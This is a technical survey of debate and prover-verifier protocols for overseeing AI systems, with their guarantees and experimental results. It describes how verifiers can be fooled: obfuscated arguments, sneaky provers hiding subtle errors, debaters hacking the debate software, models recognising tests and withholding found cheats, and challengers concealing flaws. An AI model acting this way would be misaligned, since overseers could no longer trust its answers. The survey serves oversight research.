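A debate over how many primes have at most 1,000 bits takes only about 1,000 rounds, because each round halves the range in dispute. But in each round the challenger has to know which half contains the false count, and the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting these primes takes about 2^500 steps. If the count is wrong about only one number, a challenger that guesses in every round finds the error with probability 2^−1000.

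The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. In practice, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say this claim has to be tested for each setting.

In Kilian's protocol, a limit on computing power only rules out cheating provers, and the verifier does its own checking. In a debate, the verifier relies on the honest side to find the flaw, so a limit can leave the honest side unable to find it, even if the dishonest side is equally limited.

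### Obfuscated arguments

With limited computing power, neither side would know the true number of primes. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a more troubling case, in which both sides know that a claim is false but still can't find the false step in the argument for it.

Their example concerns prime factors and can be illustrated with the number 91. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal a factor. A dishonest defender can still claim that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The challenger can easily refute this by pointing out that 7 divides 91.

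For RSA-2048, a published product of two large primes, the remainder test is still fast, but nobody has a practical way to find the factors. The defender keeps splitting the range of possible factors in two, and the challenger has to guess which half contains a factor. After 20 rounds, the chance that the challenger has guessed right every time is about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble, since judges could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more concerned by their experiments with human debaters, in which they could construct a misleading argument of this type for every physics problem they studied. The debater supports the wrong answer with many plausible subclaims, each with about a 50% chance of being false. If ten such subclaims are independent, the probability that all are true is only 0.1%. The debater therefore almost certainly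 has a false assumption to build on, but doesn't know which one it is.

A long honest argument can look much the same. Its challenger can say there must be a mistake somewhere, and a verifier that checks a few random steps will usually find nothing wrong in either argument, so it has to reject both or accept both.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the verifier can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with a written proof that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the class of conclusions the verifier can trust includes all of PSPACE.

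### Doubly efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by making the defender write out the whole computation. For a computation of T steps, the protocol is short:

1. The defender writes a transcript of all T steps, including a predicted answer to every question for the human judge.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that this step uses.
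3. The verifier reads those entries and checks the step. If the step is a question for the human judge, the verifier asks it. The defender wins if the step is correct.

An honest challenger runs the computation itself and looks for the first step where its transcript differs from the defender's. If the defender's final result is false, there is always such a step. All earlier entries are correct, so the defender's mistake must be in that step. The defender can't hide it with more computing power, because the verifier checks the step directly.

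In a contract with 1,000 clauses, the challenger can point to the fatal one, so the lawyer has to answer only one question, and the procedure doesn't need to be robust.

The table gives the resources required, where m is the length of one question for the human judge and K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| | Answers always the same | Answers vary between people |
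|---|---|---|
| Honest side's time | O(T log T) | O(K²·T log T) |
| Verifier's time | O(m log T) | O(K² + m log T) |
| Questions for the human judge | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Completeness | 1 | 3/5 |
| Soundness error | 0 | 2/5 |

These bounds require *cross-examination*, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Removing earlier messages from a model's context has the same effect. The verifier can then read only the transcript entries it needs.

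The paper's formal definition of debate limits only the honest side, which must win within its time limit even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Soundness is therefore information-theoretic, as long as somebody plays the honest challenger. The paper's introduction nevertheless refers to "two polynomial-time provers", and Chen and colleagues also describe both sides as running in polynomial time.

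As in the single-prover protocols, the honest side must predict people's answers correctly. A challenger that knows the lawyer better can win by pointing out a single wrong prediction, even if the defender's conclusion is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

If answers vary between people, the defender predicts a probability for each answer, and the verifier checks a disputed prediction by asking many people. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K·δ, where K bounds how sensitive the result is to such changes. K is small for an average, but it can be as large as the number of people when the result is whether the number of yeses is even.

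The number of human answers doesn't grow with T, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. Nobody has tried to make these constants small, and the version checked in Lean uses different ones.

The length of the transcript is a more basic limit. A model may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that answers a question in T steps, each of which takes another T steps to explain to a person. For T = 1,000,000, the full explanation has a trillion steps. The defender could save a lot of work by explaining only the step that the challenger disputes. But the challenger may not know which step to dispute, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

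The post suggests letting the challenger test whether the defender can solve the kind of problem it claims to have solved. In the factoring example, the challenger could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask for the factors. This works only for some classes of problems.

### Prover–estimator debate

A challenger that cannot find the false step may still be able to say how likely each step is to be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a protocol on this idea. The defender is called the prover, and the challenger is called the estimator:

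1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The prover splits this subclaim in turn. After d levels, a person judges the last one.

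At each level, the prover gains or loses points depending on how the estimator's new probabilities compare with its previous probability. At the last level, the person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose a false claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 99% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. These estimates are consistent with each other. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and claims that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 with probability 99% and loses 0.99 with probability 1%, so on average it gains nothing.

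The estimator could give the same answer when all 100 subclaims are true. An honest prover would then win only 0.01, although the estimator was completely wrong about the main claim. If the same thing happened at the next level, the gain would shrink to 0.0001.

The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small errors. A split of a claim into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. If a drug counts as working when most studies show a benefit, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4. An honest prover needs only one stable split to defend its claim. If it has none, it loses even though its claim is true, but false claims don't become easier to defend.

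The two guarantees make different demands on computing power. If the claim is true, a prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is. If the claim is false, the estimator has to do more computation than the prover. The theorem provides an estimator of size

O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²)

where n is the length of the input, each unit of size may include one run of the prover, and η is the extra payoff that a dishonest prover can still get. The factor q·2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims per level and more than ten billion for ten.

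Separating honest provers from dishonest ones requires η to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), so the estimator's size grows at least like ρ^(2d). Checking every subclaim would take about q^d steps, so the theorem saves work on deep arguments only if ρ² is smaller than q. When a majority of three subclaims decides a claim and all three are true, ρ is 1.5, and 2.25^d grows more slowly than 3^d. If only two of the three are true, ρ is 2, and there is no saving because 4^d grows faster than 3^d.

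The estimator's strategy also has to fit the particular prover. The proof constructs this strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers, so training has to find the strategy instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that it can adapt. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions.

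An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

### A challenger that doesn't need to find the flaw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the challenger a simpler job for the same class of problems. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the defender loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until a person judges the last one.

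Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Picking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false subclaim. If the defender had named only 50 papers, a single wrong answer could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

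The sensitivity ρ is the smallest number for which some method of random choice finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever errors changed the conclusion. Li and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as in the stability condition. This definition also covers the robust computations of Chen and colleagues, since an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε.

A false claim fails one run of the protocol with probability at least ρ^−d. For ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 14,200 runs reduce the soundness error to 2^−20. Each run needs at most one human judgement. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at every level, there are about 9.5 billion final subclaims.

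This protocol improves on prover–estimator debate in several ways. It works for each individual question, and the honest strategy for each side doesn't depend on what the other side does. The defender may have unlimited computing power, and the challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how they combine. One can infer from the protocol that a trusted program could play the challenger. The debate would then be an interactive proof with a single prover, and no second model would have to match the first.

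The protocol can't handle arguments in which every step matters. The contract with 1,000 clauses has a sensitivity of 1,000, so the defender either loses immediately or has only a 0.1% chance of being caught in a run. Many mathematical proofs have the same structure. For these, the 2025 paper suggests checking the mathematical subclaims in Lean and debating only the rest.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. The challenger and the verifier together need on the order of ρ^d answers from the oracle to catch a false claim reliably. This is consistent with doubly efficient debate, where the verifier asks the oracle only one question but the challenger has to predict all the other answers.

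The table compares what the protocols require.

| Protocol | What the honest side needs | Dishonest opponents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2018 | Unlimited computing power | All |
| Doubly efficient debate | Time for the whole computation and correct predictions of human answers | All |
| Prover–estimator debate, true claim | Answers to all subclaims and a stable argument | All |
| Prover–estimator debate, false claim | More computation than the prover and a strategy fitted to it | A given prover of limited power |
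| Sensitivity protocol, true claim | Answers to all subclaims and an argument with low sensitivity | All |
| Sensitivity protocol, false claim | A calculation of sensitivity and random choices | All |

### Are the two models equal, and is one of them truthful?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the same abilities, proper incentives to debate, and at least one model that tells the truth. They find the last assumption particularly concerning.

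The usual reply is that training can supply all of this. Irving and colleagues propose *self-play*, in which the same model plays both sides, so neither has better weights. Debate is zero-sum, so each side has a reason to expose the other's lies even if it doesn't value honesty for its own sake. In doubly efficient debate, the honest side also has an efficient strategy that makes it more likely to win, so training that rewards winning should favour that strategy.

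Self-play makes the two sides equal, but this isn't always what the protocols require. In an obfuscated argument, a challenger with the same weights as the defender can't find the flaw either. Prover–estimator debate requires an estimator with more computing power, though a developer could provide this by running the same model for longer. In doubly efficient debate, the honest side can be much weaker than its opponent, so the objection about equal abilities matters little.

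The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because an incentive to expose lies doesn't guarantee that a trained model will expose them. Irving and colleagues say they know of no theory showing that self-play should converge to perfect play. They describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, lose the ability to point out lies because neither model lies any more, and then start losing to a model that lies again. They also warn that a model could hack the debate software so that both sides always win, which would remove the incentive to expose lies.

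After training, the two models in the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues still debate when somebody uses them, but no person judges the result. The user trusts the defender's answer unless the challenger objects. If the challenger misses a false step, or finds it but doesn't report it, the user accepts a false answer, even though the theorem about the protocol is correct.

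## Is a verifier sound if it was tested only against trained provers?

Suppose a user wants to know whether a Python program does what a paragraph of English asks for. The task has no mathematical description, so nobody can prove that a verifier for it is sound. A developer can still train a verifier on good and bad programs, then test it against models that have learned to get bad programs accepted. If those models fail, the verifier has a third kind of guarantee, weaker than information-theoretic or computational soundness.

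| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Information-theoretic soundness | For every false claim and every prover P, Pr[V accepts] ≤ s |
| Computational soundness | For every false claim and every prover P that runs in polynomial time, Pr[V accepts] ≤ negl(λ) |
| Soundness relative to training | For each prover P₁, …, P_k that a given training process found, V accepts at most a fraction s of its false claims in a test |

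The condition in the last row covers only a list of provers instead of every prover, and it averages over test questions instead of covering every false claim. A verifier that always accepts one particular false claim can therefore still meet it.

The evidence is also statistical. If a trained prover submits 3,000 false answers and the verifier rejects them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the verifier accepts at most 0.1% of that prover's false answers to similar questions. Bounding the error at 2^−40 with the same confidence would take more than three trillion false answers, and the result would still apply only to that prover.

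### A game between two networks

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training the prover and verifier together. The verifier is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is trained to make the verifier answer yes, whether or not that is correct. Each loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to the correct answer (for the verifier's loss) or to yes (for the prover's loss). The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

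The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. In a simple version, the verifier has to decide whether a hidden bit is 1, and both values are equally likely. The prover can send either the true bit or a blank message.

- If the verifier commits first, it can decide to say yes only to the message "1". The prover's best reply is to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier never makes a mistake.
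- If the prover commits first to revealing the bit, the verifier says no with certainty whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. The prover does better by always sending a blank, so the verifier can only guess.
- If both commit at once, the good protocol is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no reason to send a useful one.

The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise it could choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, and never learn to check anything.

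When the verifier commits first, Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as the available verifiers include a sound one. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If a prover could fool the verifier, the best possible prover would do so, and the verifier would do better by switching to a sound strategy. The theorem thus assumes a prover that finds the best reply to any verifier, but training may find only a weaker reply.

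In one experiment, each 10 × 10 image contained one blue or red plus sign, three pixels wide. The verifier could look at only parts of the image, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier learned to look where the prover pointed. If there was no blue plus, the prover pointed to the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected the claim.

Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained a prover further to attack it. The verifier rejected every false claim. When they instead used an optimiser to adjust the messages directly, it rejected 99% of false claims. These figures are the best from four training runs. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim.

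A hand-written verifier could do this job with a soundness error of 0. The prover would name one of the 64 possible positions, and a program would check the nine pixels there. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the learned verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find. Kilian's protocol has such proofs too, but to produce one the prover has to find a hash collision or get very lucky, while no similar problem protects the learned verifier.

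### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) scaled the game up to language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, using school-level word problems. One model played both a helpful prover and a sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. Training rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it.

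The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one problem from a late round, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and arrives at $100 per person. The only error is the division, which should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

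Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family. This is weaker than the formal definitions but stronger than anything a test can show. A family of networks with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible weight settings, but the researchers tested the verifiers with three kinds of attack.

The results depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computation used to train it:

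- With 1% of the prover's computation, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round.
- With 0.1%, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.
- With 0.01%, training became unstable.
- A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

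In one study, 75 participants with up to 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. But the training that improves the verifier also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving. In a smaller pilot study, which had design flaws, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions.

A verifier can do well in such tests without learning to find errors. At the end of the first round, a very small network could identify almost perfectly which of the two provers had written a solution. A verifier could therefore reject the sneaky prover's work because of its style, and a deceptive prover that wrote like the helpful one would fool it. By the last round, the small network did little better than chance. Under a different reward, the two styles remained easy to distinguish throughout training.

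These models are now several generations old, but later work has taken up two problems the study left open. First, the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a separate translator, which must rewrite a fixed model's solution in an easily checked form without changing the answer. The paper's definition of a checkable prover requires that no adversarial proof can trick the verifier, a condition that training can only approximate. Second, the verifier reads one message and cannot ask questions.

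### Average error and worst-case error

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions and found a gap in the earlier theory. In the game of Anil and colleagues, equilibria match valid proof systems only under certain restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same question. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

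Average error can rank verifiers in the wrong order. Suppose verifier A always accepts one false claim in a thousand and makes no other mistakes, while verifier B accepts any false claim with probability 10%. A's average error is 0.1%, so it looks a hundred times better than B. But A's soundness error is 1, because a prover that makes one of those false claims always succeeds. B's soundness error is 0.1. Six independent runs reduce it to one in a million, but leave A's at 1.

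Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base the game on worst-case error. The verifier minimises

(highest error on any true claim) + (highest error on any false claim)

and the prover tries to make the first term small and the second large. They prove that a protocol is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier committing first. To use the theorem, training has to find the verifier's worst claims as well as the best cheating prover. A low average error is enough only if the problem is regular in a precise sense. Otherwise training needs an adversary that can produce any possible claim.

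The table lists the main protocols compared, with the class of problems each can handle in theory. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

| Protocol | Provers | Conversation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | One message from the prover | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2, with opposite goals | One message from a prover | MA |
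| Debate | 2, with opposite goals | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2, unable to communicate | Several rounds | NEXP |

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs of about ten points each were the same apart from the labels on the points. The verifier was limited so that it could not solve the task alone. With one prover and several rounds, it learned to answer almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution that works only if the verifier can ask questions. The verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other.

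The second experiment was close to the Python example. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the two versions of the neural interactive proof improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. A later change to the training procedure made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of this advantage probably came from how the researchers had originally trained that verifier.

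To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. The version with two provers did best at first, and debate did particularly well after the change in training. This measure detects the kind of mistake verifier A makes, but only on the test programs and with the provers from the experiment. They say that nobody should treat the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

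### When the cheating prover only has to keep up

The method in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al., 2022) does not require the best possible cheating prover. Its verifier, Arthur, classifies an image after seeing only a few of its features. One prover, Merlin, picks features that lead Arthur to the right class, and another, Morgana, picks features that lead him to a wrong one.

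Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Merlin might send a patch of sky from the left corner to mean "boat" and one from the right corner to mean "plane". Arthur would always be right, even though the patches reveal nothing about boats or planes. But Morgana can send the same patches with the opposite meaning. If Arthur classifies well with Merlin's features and also resists Morgana's, Merlin's features must carry real information about the class.

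For this to work, Morgana has to be roughly as good at finding misleading features as Merlin is at finding helpful ones. If Morgana is much weaker, it may have failed to discover the code. Comparable strength is a weaker requirement than a perfect adversary, and developers can make it plausible by giving both provers the same architecture and training. But the guarantee is about how informative the features are, and it doesn't rule out that a prover stronger than Morgana could fool Arthur.

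### Does the error fall with every round?

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) use two language models without any special training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. They write that in an interactive proof, a false claim that survives each round with probability q survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. For q = 1/2 and T = 12, this bound is one in 4,096.

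The formula holds only if a false claim that has survived every earlier round still has at most probability q of surviving the next. Suppose half of all false claims are about chemistry, and the verifier always accepts these but always rejects the others. In the first round, a false claim survives with probability 1/2. All the survivors are about chemistry, so they survive every later round. After 12 rounds the error is still 1/2, about 2,000 times what the formula predicts. In the test with squares, a fresh coin toss in each round prevents this, but questioning by a language model does not.

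Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees do not apply to language models, and they measure performance instead. The verifier can accept on the first turn, so raising their 12-turn limit would not force a false answer to pass more checks. One pair of models averaged 1.7 challenges per question.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) splits the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. The table shows how often the verifier accepted an answer that the prover never changed. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder and covers more subjects.

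| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

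On the harder questions, Haiku accepted a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. If so, this is the chemistry example in practice, and more rounds of the same questioning would not help.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6%), or 18 (9%) when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. This difference could be due to chance. Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than these deliberate ones, perhaps because honest mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for both models. A test with a deceptive prover can therefore underestimate how often the verifier accepts wrong answers in ordinary use. Sonnet was only following instructions, and training it against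 Haiku might have raised its success rate.

### How to make the rounds count

Zhang and colleagues show what a verifier needs for the error to fall with each round, even if the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be a lower bound on the probability that the person does so. The bound for one round is then

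q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Both bounds must hold after every possible conversation. The verifier starts with a score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. It accepts when the score reaches 1/δ and rejects after any failure. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises, even if the rounds are dependent, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

The main example is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. An organiser checks one random requirement per round. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a check misses it with probability 0.99, so q = 0.99. If the organiser carries out only 90% of checks correctly and the rest always pass, q̄ is 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting the flawed schedule to 5%.

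A correct schedule might not pass that many checks, because one mistake by the organiser can get it rejected. With 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is almost zero. With 99.9% reliability, 299 checks are enough, and an honest prover that always gives adequate answers has at least a 74% chance of acceptance.

Other checks need far fewer rounds. To verify a claimed matrix product AB = C, the verifier can pick a random column vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, so it passes five checks done without mistakes with probability at most about 3.1%. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate an error rate of 3.3% for five such checks and 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices in full.

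In both examples, q comes from the verifier's own random choice, so no prover can make it worse. The weak point is c, because if the organiser always misreads times after midnight, c is 0 for a conflict at that hour, even if 99.9% of other checks are correct. An average success rate from a user study would not reveal this. Nobody has yet measured these rates with people. A language model in the same role would need a bound that holds against every prover.

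### What is a failed search for cheats worth?

For many tasks, developers have no alternative to training against adversaries. They cannot write a provably sound verifier for the Python example, but a learned verifier can still catch most bad programs. Developers can also repeat the training as provers improve, and Kirchner and colleagues found that attacks generally took longer to succeed in later rounds. If people use one of the provers from the test, the results are direct evidence about that prover.

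The evidence becomes much weaker when the prover changes. If a prover finds no cheat in 8,000 training steps, that doesn't show how many steps would be enough. A prover that is larger, starts from different weights or receives a different reward may find one immediately. A model that recognised the test could also hold back a cheat it had already found. Kirchner and colleagues note that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against adversarial inputs has had limited success, which is a reason to expect undiscovered weaknesses in learned verifiers too.

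Confidence in standard hash functions also rests on failed searches for collisions, but many independent groups have done the searching. Each training run produces a new learned verifier, and usually only its developers have attacked it. Fooling that verifier would not contradict any wider assumption, whereas regular cheating in Kilian's protocol would contradict the assumption that hash collisions are hard to find. There is also no formula for how many training steps it takes to fool a larger verifier, as there is for how many attempts a blind collision search takes.

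For these reasons, developers should report these test results as the amount of compute used in the attacks they tried, along with the prover's size, starting point, reward and number of steps. They can also narrow the learned verifier's task. In the Python example, an ordinary program can run the code on test cases, and a proof checker can verify any formalised part of the specification. The learned verifier then only has to check whether those tests and formal statements match the English paragraph.
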